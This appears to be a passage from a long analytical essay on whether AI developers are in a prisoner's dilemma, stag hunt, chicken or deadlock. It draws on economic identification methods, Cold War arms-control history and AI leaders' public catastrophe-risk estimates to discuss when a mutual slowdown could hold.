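Developers have more options than racing or restraint because they can vary their speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. They risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm's technology exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Pacing means advancing no faster than that threshold.

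In the model's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. If the leader is close enough to the threshold, it slows down or pauses while it waits. The firms are then on their way to mutual restraint, but an observer at that point would see one racing and the other holding back, and might well conclude that they were playing chicken. A leader that is already past the threshold may even race a little further before it pauses.

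The same payoffs can also support opposite outcomes. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. Permanent pacing from a level start cannot be an equilibrium if the model's overall measure of the danger of racing is below 0.5, and permanent racing cannot be one if it is above 1. Between those values, both are possible. At 0.9, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 times its current profit rate by racing from the start, and 0.3396 times that rate by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again. The leader therefore races for a gain of about 1.5%, although both firms would do better if they paced together. Their racing shows that each expects the other to race, but not that either would refuse to pace.

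### Payoffs that move and companies that disagree

Past racing is a poor guide to a firm's current preferences if the technology has since become more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm compares the rate at which further development would raise its profits with the rate at which disaster might strike. Racing is the dominant strategy while the profit rate is higher. Once the disaster rate is higher, the firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races, as in a stag hunt. In one of their examples, further development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.8 when the two firms are level, while the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows by about half in each unit of time. The rates cross after roughly 3.5 units, and the firms' behaviour before then gives no sign of the change.

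In the model, if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither ever goes past the crossing point. If they learn of a stop only after a delay, they may keep racing forever, and an observer could easily miss that their preferences had changed.

Giving a company a single payoff order is also a simplification. Suppose a company's founders have stag hunt preferences, its investors have deadlock preferences, and its staff would restrain whatever the rival did. If all three groups have an equal vote, the company restrains when its rival restrains, because the founders and staff outvote the investors. It races when its rival races, because the founders then side with the investors. From outside, the company appears to have stag hunt preferences. If the investors gain control in the next funding round, the company races whatever its rival does, although nobody's preferences or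 beliefs have changed.

There is some evidence of such differences. By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. We can learn something about the staff from their signatures, but much less about what the companies would choose.

### What economists can recover from play

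Economists use the term "identification" for working out payoffs from observed play. In *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, Sprumont (2000) supposes that an observer sees the players' joint choice for every set of actions open to them, and asks what preferences could explain the pattern. The choices might be Nash equilibria, as when each player acts separately, or Pareto optima, as when the players cooperate and reach outcomes that cannot be improved for one without making another worse off. For two players who always settle on a single joint action, Sprumont shows that any pattern that fits the first explanation also fits the second, with suitable preferences, but some patterns fit only the second.

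Two developers that each race whenever they can could be acting separately in a prisoner's dilemma, or they could be acting as a team whose members both think more development is better, whoever does it. Even a complete record of their choices, including what they chose as each option was removed in turn, would not distinguish these explanations. An observer would also need independent evidence about their preferences.

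Economists who study real markets usually have many small contests to compare. *Empirical models of discrete games* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) develops methods for cases where a researcher sees only decisions, such as whether a firm enters a market. If there is room for one firm but not two, the payoffs don't determine which firm enters, just as they don't determine which driver swerves in chicken. But exactly one firm enters either way, so a researcher can analyse the number of entrants while ignoring which firm it was, as *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) explains. This does not work in a stag hunt, where the number of racers is zero in one equilibrium and two in the other.

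Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete because it sometimes predicts several outcomes without determining which will occur. One of Tamer's solutions is to find conditions so extreme that one player's choice is certain, so only the other player's decision needs explaining. De Paula gives an example from US airlines. Long routes are very unattractive to Southwest but slightly attractive to the traditional carriers, so researchers can study the traditional carriers' decisions on routes that Southwest is likely to avoid.

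When no such conditions exist, a researcher may still be able to narrow the payoffs to a range, which economists call partial identification. De Paula illustrates this with an example from Boyan Jovanovic, which we can restate for two developers.

Suppose racing is worth 0 to each developer. A developer that restrains itself loses an amount that varies randomly between 0 and 1 each quarter, independently of the other's loss. If both restrain themselves, each also gains a fixed benefit b, which is less than 1. The developers know both losses, but the observer sees only what they do. When both losses are below b, the developers are in a stag hunt, and both may restrain themselves or both may race. When either loss is above b, at least one developer prefers to race whatever the other does, so both race.

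The chance that both costs are below b is b². If both developers restrain in 9% of quarters over a very long record, b² must be at least 0.09, so b could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. If b is 0.3, the developers restrain every time mutual restraint is possible, and more restraint would require different payoffs. If b is 0.9, mutual restraint is possible in 81% of quarters but they manage it in only one in nine of those, so more trust might be enough to increase it. A record of unbroken racing would be even less informative, because it would be consistent with every value of b from 0 to 1.

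Computer scientists study a more general form of this problem under the name inverse game theory. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes an inverse game as a game without its payoffs, together with the strategies the players used. The task is to find payoffs that would make those strategies an equilibrium. Without further assumptions, far too many sets of payoffs would do so. For example, if every outcome is worth zero to everyone, any behaviour is an equilibrium.

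*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed behaviour, rather than choosing one. It shows that rare actions make this estimation especially difficult. If a player in equilibrium never pauses, racing must be at least as good for it as pausing, but if it pauses at random once in a hundred times, the two must be equally good, because otherwise it would never mix them. An observer would need about 300 occasions to be 95% sure of seeing at least one such pause. No frontier developer has had close to 300 chances to pause a major training run, and each chance came with different models, rivals and risks.

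### Racing and being in a race

These methods all assume that players understand their own situation. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions that assumption for AI. Chess champions who play chess fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers are making a mistake, and they are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters. Similarly, people may be building AI as fast as they can although going fast does not serve even their selfish interests.

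Grace compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The comparison is imperfect, because a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it, while an AI system that escaped one company's control could harm everyone. This shared danger may give a developer a reason to race against careless rivals. But even if the comparison fails, racing is still different from having good reason to race.

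The distinction matters because developers use the race as a justification. Grace points out that people impose heavy burdens on others because winning is so important, and give up on coordination because they assume that their rivals have every incentive to keep going. Both arguments hold only if the incentives reward racing, and the fact that everybody is racing doesn't establish that they do.

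At best, behaviour reveals payoffs as the developer sees them. In the RAND model's illustrative figures, a player that puts the shared loss from disaster at 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. If the true loss is 3, it is in a stag hunt without knowing it. An analyst needs the player's mistaken estimate to predict what it will do next, and the true figure to judge whether mutual restraint would serve its interests. Surveys in which decision-makers rank the four outcomes measure payoffs more directly than behaviour does, but they too record the game respondents believe they are playing.

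## How earlier arms races and crises were classified

Political scientists tried to work out which game governments were playing long before anyone asked the same about AI companies. They had three kinds of evidence: government documents, politicians' survey answers, and concessions that a government seeking the upper hand would have been unlikely to make.

### Reading preferences from archives

In 1971 Glenn Snyder, of the University at Buffalo, published a paper on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. Zagare (2018) calls it seminal in *The Deterrence Project*, a collection of papers from Snyder's research centre. In a crisis, racing corresponds to standing firm and restraint to giving ground. T is then the payoff from winning, R from a compromise, P from a clash that may mean war, and S from backing down. To tell the two games apart, one has to know whether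 a government would rather fight than back down. It would in a prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it would rather back down, so a convincing threat can move it.

Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing then tested theories of bargaining and decision-making against sixteen historical crises in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), which Oye describes as an extended reinterpretation of crisis bargaining in light of payoff structures. According to Zagare, eleven staff and students wrote the case studies, some as long as a book. The team wrote up thirteen of the crises in depth and studied the other three (Bosnia in 1908, the United States and Japan in 1940–41, and the Yom Kippur alert of 1973) less fully. Snyder and Diesing both took notes on whatever in the studies bore on the theories, and Diesing also used a coding sheet, probably for the chapter on how governments process information.

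How a crisis ended is weak evidence of what each side preferred, so working backwards from endings would have been much quicker but unreliable. The crisis between the United States and Japan ended in war, which, like mutual racing, fits more than one game. It could even have been a game of chicken, if each side expected the other to give way and found out too late that it wouldn't.

Inferring a government's preferences from the outcome of a crisis is also circular. If a historian concludes that a government preferred war to backing down because it went to war, and then uses that preference to explain the war, no document could contradict the explanation. Similarly, a historian who classified crises as chicken because one side yielded would find that chicken usually ends with one side yielding, but only because of how the crises were classified.

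Documents written before the outcome help with this, although they can be hard to interpret too. American firmness towards Japan could mean that President Roosevelt expected Japan to back down, or that he knew war was coming and did not want to be blamed for starting it. His private papers might settle the matter, unless he also hid his expectations from his colleagues. And a note that reads only "they will arm whatever we do" doesn't show whether its writer thought the rival was in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock.

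Later recollections are worse evidence. In April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met the American secretary of state, George Shultz, to discuss missile cuts. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) compares two accounts Gorbachev gave of the meeting. In his 1996 memoirs he called it a "milestone". But at the time he told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner cabinet, that Shultz had brought nothing new and had not matched Soviet concessions. A historian who had only the memoirs would think Gorbachev trusted the Americans more than he did at the time.

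Harrison Wagner warned that these games were the wrong models. If he was right, coding the cases more carefully would not help much. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* calls for better models of how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them.

### The perceptual dilemma

Researchers had usually treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower most wants to be armed while the other is not. Scott Plous, a psychologist at Stanford, tested this more directly in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), using survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, together with public declarations from both countries. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, each side ranked mutual disarmament first, but it thought the other side most wanted to be the only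 one armed.

Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. The two sides do not share one payoff table, and the table that each has in mind is wrong. The stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma numbers used earlier can illustrate it. Both sides really have stag hunt payoffs, but A believes that B has the dilemma's. A therefore sees the following game, with its own payoff first in each cell:

| | B disarms | B arms |
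|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A mistakenly believes that arming is B's dominant strategy, so it expects B to arm. A then arms too, because that gets it 2 instead of 0. B makes the same mistake about A and also arms. Both end up with 2, although both would get 4 if they disarmed. Each sees the other arm, as it predicted, and so has no reason to reconsider.

Doubts about a rival can also keep both sides racing in an ordinary stag hunt, but there each side may know that the other would like to cooperate and worry only that the other will race out of fear. In a perceptual dilemma, each side misjudges what the other wants. How long such mistakes last may depend on whether they are public. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model conflict between two sides that misread each other and find that public misperceptions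 eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the sides in conflict.

The Soviet half of the survey relies on stand-ins and official declarations, and a government that wanted an advantage would also have declared support for disarmament. On the American side, senators vote on weapons but do not command them. A bigger problem is that people like to think well of their own side. A senator who secretly wanted American superiority might still put mutual disarmament first because it sounds better, and would feel no such pressure when describing Soviet preferences. If respondents on both sides did this, the answers would look like a perceptual dilemma even if the true game were a prisoner's dilemma.

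One way round this is to see how people respond to a cooperative first move. In an experiment, Plous (1987) compared a strategy that simply matched the other player's choices with one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then started matching. In theory, the cooperative opening should work better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. A player in a perceptual dilemma already wants to cooperate and needs only a reason to believe that the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the opening mostly gives the other player something to exploit.

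### How large a concession must be

A state that says "we would disarm if you did" gives its rival little reason to believe it, because a state that planned to cheat would say the same. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asks when a risky concession can be more convincing. In his theory, some states have stag hunt preferences and others have prisoner's dilemma preferences. Each state knows its own preferences but not its rival's, and "trust" is the probability it gives to the rival having stag hunt preferences. Either kind of state is hurt if it makes a concession and the rival exploits it, but a state with prisoner's dilemma preferences also gives up a chance to exploit the rival, which is the outcome it wants most. It is therefore less willing to make the concession, so a concession of the right size can show which kind of state made it.

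The theory has two rounds. The second is the one that matters most, and the first is an opportunity to build trust on something smaller or larger. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested it in a laboratory with real money, and their payoffs give a convenient example. In the second round:

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt player | $0.67 | $1 | $0.33 | $0 |
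| Dilemma player | $1 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 |

The first-round payoffs are these amounts multiplied by the stakes. If the stakes are 0.5, for example, a stag hunt player earns $0.50 from mutual cooperation in the first round.

Suppose trust is one-third and everyone expects stag hunt players to cooperate in the first round and dilemma players to defect. Anyone who cooperates is then taken for a stag hunt player. With stakes of 1, a stag hunt player who cooperates has a one-third chance of $1 in the first round, worth $0.33. In the second round, it has a one-third chance of another $1 and a two-thirds chance of $0.33, worth $0.56, for a total of $0.89. If it defects instead, it expects $0.44 in the first round and gets $0.33 in the second because nobody trusts it, for a total of $0.78. The next table gives the same calculation for both players at three levels of stakes.

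| First-round stakes | Stag hunt player: cooperates / defects | Dilemma player: cooperates / defects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.72 / $0.56 | $0.67 / $0.61 | Too cheap: both want to cooperate |
| 1 | $0.89 / $0.78 | $0.78 / $0.89 | Only the stag hunt player cooperates |
| 3 | $1.56 / $1.67 | $1.22 / $2.00 | Too dear: neither cooperates |

At stakes of 0.5, a dilemma player gains by pretending to be friendly, because it can cheat when more is at stake. At stakes of 3, even a stag hunt player finds the risk too great. On these payoffs, cooperation distinguishes the two kinds of player when the stakes are between two-thirds and 2.

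With less trust, the first step has to be smaller. If trust is only 10%, the step has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. Some range always works, so Kydd is optimistic that well-meaning states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at the start. But when trust is low the range is very narrow, and a state would have to know its rival's payoffs rather precisely to find it.

The experiment had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. It is especially useful because the experimenters assigned the players' preferences and so, unlike historians, knew what they were. Cooperative signals were more informative when the stakes were higher. Stag hunt players sent less than 60% of these signals at stakes of 0.2 and nearly 85% at stakes of 2. Pairs of stag hunt players also did best at intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts.

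However, they did much worse than it predicts. Even under the best conditions, when each player knew that the other had a two-thirds chance of being a stag hunt player, only 54% of stag hunt pairs cooperated in the second round. When that chance was one-third, 60–80% of stag hunt pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Judging the players by whether they ended up cooperating would have misclassified a large share of them.

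Many seem to have been too suspicious. In situations where cooperating in the first round would have paid, stag hunt players refused to do so 43% of the time. Those who refused were also worse at judging others, and guessed the other player's preferences correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. (Yoder and Haynes point out that experienced policymakers might do better than students.)

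### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical example is Gorbachev, whose concessions helped end the Cold War. Several of them led to the INF Treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to Reagan's planned missile shield as a condition for a deal on these missiles. In June he accepted inspections at missile factories and storage sites, and in July he offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe. Kydd argues that a Soviet Union that wanted to exploit American restraint would have been much less willing to make these concessions, so the Americans had good reason to trust it more.

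Some scholars reply that Gorbachev had no choice, because the Soviet economy could not support the arms race. If so, his concessions reflect what the country could afford and are weak evidence of what it would have done with more money. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness mattered but doubt that it was enough to explain the concessions. They argue that Gorbachev's closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have taken a harder line under the same pressures.

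Others say the concessions sacrificed almost nothing, since the Soviet Union still had more than enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the terms of the example above, the stakes were too low, so a hostile Soviet Union could have made the same offers. Wheeler and colleagues answer that a concession should be judged by how risky it looks to the people making it. The Soviet general staff, the defence ministry and the KGB had all opposed an earlier decision to allow inspections, and the chief of the general staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator who supported it of "state treason". This is fair evidence that some Soviet leaders thought the risk was real, but weaker evidence about Gorbachev, who may have disagreed with them because he thought the risk was small.

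The American response also fits the simple version of the theory badly. In the two-round game, a player whose cooperation goes unanswered concludes that its rival is hostile and stops cooperating. The Reagan administration did not match Gorbachev's concessions, yet he made bigger ones. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this partly to trust that came before the concessions, because his meetings with Reagan had persuaded Gorbachev that Reagan would not take advantage of him, and partly to trust that came afterwards, because the Americans did not do so.

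A rival can also treat good behaviour as a cover for cheating, in which case no concession, however large, can reassure it. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating on arms treaties, and took apparent compliance as a sign that it was hiding the cheating well.

### Evidence of the same kind for AI companies

Many governments open their archives after a few decades, but AI companies have no duty to do so, and anyone who wants to know whether a slowdown is possible cannot wait that long. Lawsuits sometimes force companies to release internal emails and board papers, which can show what executives thought before they knew how things would turn out. But lawyers choose these documents to win a case, and they may not show what a company would do if its rivals slowed down.

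It would be quicker to survey executives and senior researchers anonymously, having them rate the four outcomes for their own company and for each rival. This could distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock, provided the survey covered a slowdown and a full halt separately. The ratings would also show how confident a company must be that its rival will slow down before it does so itself. For example, an executive who gave R = 8, T = 6, P = 2 and S = −4 should slow down only if at least 75% confident that the rival would too.

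People would still be tempted to flatter their own company, as Plous's respondents may have flattered their own country. This bias would be easier to check for in the AI industry than it was in the Cold War, because researchers often move between rival companies. Those who have worked at two could rate both, and their answers would show whether each company's view of its rival was too negative.

Concessions that involve a real sacrifice are the only kind of evidence companies produce without being asked, and the training pauses of 2026 may be examples. As critics did with Gorbachev, we have to ask whether the company had the resources to keep going, and whether a company that meant to pull ahead later could have made the same pause without giving up much.

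## What leaders' risk estimates imply

Until someone runs such a survey, the nearest substitute is what company leaders say in public. Several have estimated the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. A leader who puts it at one in five may want everybody to slow down, but we can't tell from the estimate alone. We also need to know how bad the leader thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be, and how much of the danger a slowdown would remove.

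### From a probability to a payoff order

Suppose each developer gets 0 if nobody builds advanced AI. A developer that builds it first, and safely, gets W, which is positive. The other gets L. A catastrophe gives both of them D, which is negative. Let p be the chance that the first system to arrive causes a catastrophe, and suppose that if both developers race, each is equally likely to be first. Then

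- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when T is below 0, which happens when

p > W / (W − D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = −9), the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The game is a stag hunt above the threshold and usually a prisoner's dilemma below it, although below it the game can also be deadlock if losing is not so bad. For example, with L = 0 and D = −9, the developers are in deadlock while the risk is under about 5%, in a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and in a stag hunt above 10%.

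The formula does not include L, the payoff from losing, or the odds of winning. A stronger fear of losing therefore cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the belief threshold, which is how sure a developer must be that its rival will slow down before it slows down too. At a 20% risk with D = −9, that threshold is 44% if losing is worth −1 and 71% if losing is worth −5.

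Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to fear losing in this sense. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quotes him on two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of it, or a single person, company or country could use it to impose a worldview on everyone else. A leader with both fears could sincerely prefer a mutual slowdown and still refuse to start one without strong assurances.

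### Why one figure is not enough

Like the RAND model, this one rules out chicken, because the risk is the same whether one developer races or both do. To allow for chicken, we need separate risks for one developer racing alone and for both racing. The next table uses the illustrative values W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
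| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −1.0 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.40 | Chicken |
| 20% | 35% | −1.0 | 0 | −3.15 | −2.6 | Harmony |

The risk from racing alone determines whether a developer would race against a restrained rival. Whether it would give way to a racing rival depends on how much higher the risk is when both race. If racing alone carries a 5% risk, the game becomes chicken once racing together carries more than about 16%. Two independent projects with a 5% risk each would carry a combined risk of just under 10%, so adding a second racer would make the game chicken only if the competition also made both developers careless.

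Interviewers usually ask leaders for only one risk estimate. That estimate presumably describes the world the leader expects, in which several companies are racing, so it is closer to the second column than the first. A leader who says 20% could therefore be in a stag hunt or in chicken.

The model also treats mutual restraint as never building the technology, whereas the leaders who talk about restraint mostly mean building it more slowly, which leaves some risk. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk, whether one developer races or both, and a mutual slowdown would cut this to 15%, with each developer still equally likely to be first. R is then −1.35, which is below T at −1.0, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma despite the 20% risk from racing. If the slowdown would cut the risk to 5%, R is −0.45 and they are in a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when the risk under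 a slowdown is about 11%, so on these payoffs a slowdown has to remove nearly half the risk before a developer would keep to it without being forced.

In their best-known statements, leaders talk about how dangerous AI is but hardly ever about how much safer a given delay would make it, and they give no figure for that effect. This seems to me the most important gap in the public record.

### What leaders have said

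People in the industry call the probability of catastrophe p(doom), but they don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei has said that he hates the term, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), but he gives an estimate when asked, and his estimates have stayed in much the same range since he spoke to Fortune (2023). Altman would not give even a range when a reporter asked him on Capitol Hill for TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

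The figure that alarmed the public came from an employee. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and gave his own estimate. The same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and issued a warning, which Chivers describes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The table adds estimates by Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, from Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025).

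| Who | When | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | Fortune |
| Musk | By June 2025 | As high as 20% | AI destroys the world | Axios |
| Pichai | 2025 | "actually pretty high" | The "underlying risk" | Axios |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Altman | July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | TMZ |
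| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Christiano | September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control very soon | Chivers |

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the risk "definitely non-zero" without giving a figure. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that he called for action in the "precious window" before AGI.

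These estimates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could happen without extinction, so it may belong with a milder D than Hubinger's 10%. If the outcomes Amodei has in mind are on average three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 25%, equal to his estimate. If they are nine times as bad, his estimate is well above the threshold and implies a stag hunt.

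The period an estimate covers also matters, and it tends to change when people repeat the estimate. Hubinger wrote about the next decade, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post and then paraphrases it as a risk by 2030. Altman's interviewer at *Fortune* also asked about the end of the decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk between September 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 2.5% a year.

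Pichai called himself an optimist because he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows. A low estimate that relies on people rallying already assumes that somebody will hold back, so it doesn't measure how safe it would be to race. Christiano's wording is closer to what a payoff table needs, which is the risk of a particular course of action. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This implies a far higher p for careless racing than any overall estimate in the table.

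Altman's statements imply a lower limit on the ratio of harm to benefit. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports him saying that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable, and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. Someone who turns down a 10% risk when the alternative is not building must think catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But Altman gives no probability. Asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Amodei has given a probability but no ratio, so neither man's statements are enough to show which game his own company is playing. Combining Amodei's probability with Altman's limit would not solve this, because the result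 would not represent either man's view.

### If companies count only their profits

A company that cared only about profit would weigh the risk differently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pace themselves to a rising safety threshold and that lose only their future profits in a disaster. Three rates set the boundaries between racing and pacing. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed.

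If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β). By pacing together they therefore give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The model compares these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing from the threshold as costly as it actually is. (The actual rate may climb as the firms pull further ahead of safety.)

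| Effective hazard | What can last from a level start |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The first row holds because no rival can overtake a firm that starts level and races forever. Such a firm earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. If that is more than it would earn if both paced, no arrangement to pace forever can last.

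By payoff order, the low region is a deadlock, since both firms do better if both race than if both pace. The middle region resembles a stag hunt, and the high region resembles harmony. In part of the middle region, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if firms can hide their progress for long enough.

Faster safety research favours pacing, mainly because it shrinks the growth that pacing sacrifices. In the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5), the boundaries were 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at nine-tenths of full speed instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 leaves only racing in the first case and only pacing in the second. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. Between the boundaries, firms could either race or pace, depending on what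 each expects of the other. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts more.

We can compare the leaders' estimates with the lower boundary. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% is a hazard of about 1% a year, and a 25% risk is about 3%. Two firms that expected pacing to lower their annual profit growth by even five percentage points would race at either figure. That could change if most of the danger fell in a single year, when the hazard might be 10% or more. Still, risks that sound intolerable to the public can be too small to restrain a company that stands to lose only its profits. According to the model's footnote, firms that counted some of the harm to society would find it easier to pace.

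The simpler formula gives the same result. Suppose a company is worth 1 today, would be worth 5 if it won, and would be worth nothing after a catastrophe. Compared with today, W is 4 and D is −1, so the threshold is 80%. The company's chief executive would lose more in a catastrophe, because he would die along with everyone else. A leader's risk estimate may therefore put the leader in a stag hunt but the company's shareholders in a prisoner's dilemma, if they consider only the value of their shares.

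### Sincerity and the value of winning

Stating a probability carries no penalty and commits nobody to act, so the estimates are what game theorists call cheap talk. They could be biased in either direction. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The marketing theory makes some sense, because a technology that could end the world also sounds like one worth investing in. But Amodei was giving similar numbers in 2023, long before the offering. Leaders also have a financial reason to understate the risks. In a January 2026 essay, covered in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*, Amodei argued that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year and that this will tempt powerful people to play down its risks.

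Altman has at least attached an action to his words. He cited safety when he ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. But he also told *Fortune*, which Reuters cites, that the company felt no pressure to go public, which suggests that the delay was not very expensive. Delaying a share sale also doesn't slow the training of a model. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), he says he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development altogether. That statement is about investors, and it leaves open what he would do if a rival kept going.

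Shendruk objects that the estimates have no data behind them and that their precision lends authority to a guess. The objection to their precision is fair. Axios similarly writes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outside estimates are no more settled. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Still, a rough guess is enough if every plausible value falls on the same side of the threshold. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game is the same whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

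W is at least as uncertain as p, and leaders may set it very high. Altman believes that AI will eventually cure all diseases. Amodei said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that his father's death drives his urgency about AI's benefits. People who think this way expect a slowdown to cause deaths too, and they might be among those who die. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and a leader who puts the risk at 25% would still rather race against a restrained rival. Musk went further in July 2025. He thought AI would most likely turn out well, but said that if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". An offhand remark is too little evidence for a payoff table, but someone who thought catastrophe was 99 times as bad as success is good would not say this.

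If the estimates are sincere, these leaders' continued racing counts against harmony, a game in which a developer would restrain itself whatever the others did. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September 2026 depend on the whole industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. One would expect such a proposal equally in a stag hunt and in a prisoner's dilemma with someone to enforce the deal.

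### Believing oneself the safer winner

So far the risk has been the same whichever developer wins. Suppose instead that a developer puts the risk at 5% if it wins the race and at 20% if its rival does. The first row below gives its payoffs, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9 as before, and mutual restraint again meaning that nobody builds. The second row gives the payoffs as they might look to an outsider who thinks the two developers are equally careful.

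| Risk if it wins / if its rival wins | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.05 | −2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12.5% / 12.5% | −0.25 | 0 | −1.125 | −2.0 | Stag hunt |

The overall risk of a race is 12.5% in both rows, so a leader who gave an interviewer that figure could be in either game. If each of two developers thinks it is safer than the other by this margin, both will see a prisoner's dilemma, while the outsider sees a stag hunt.

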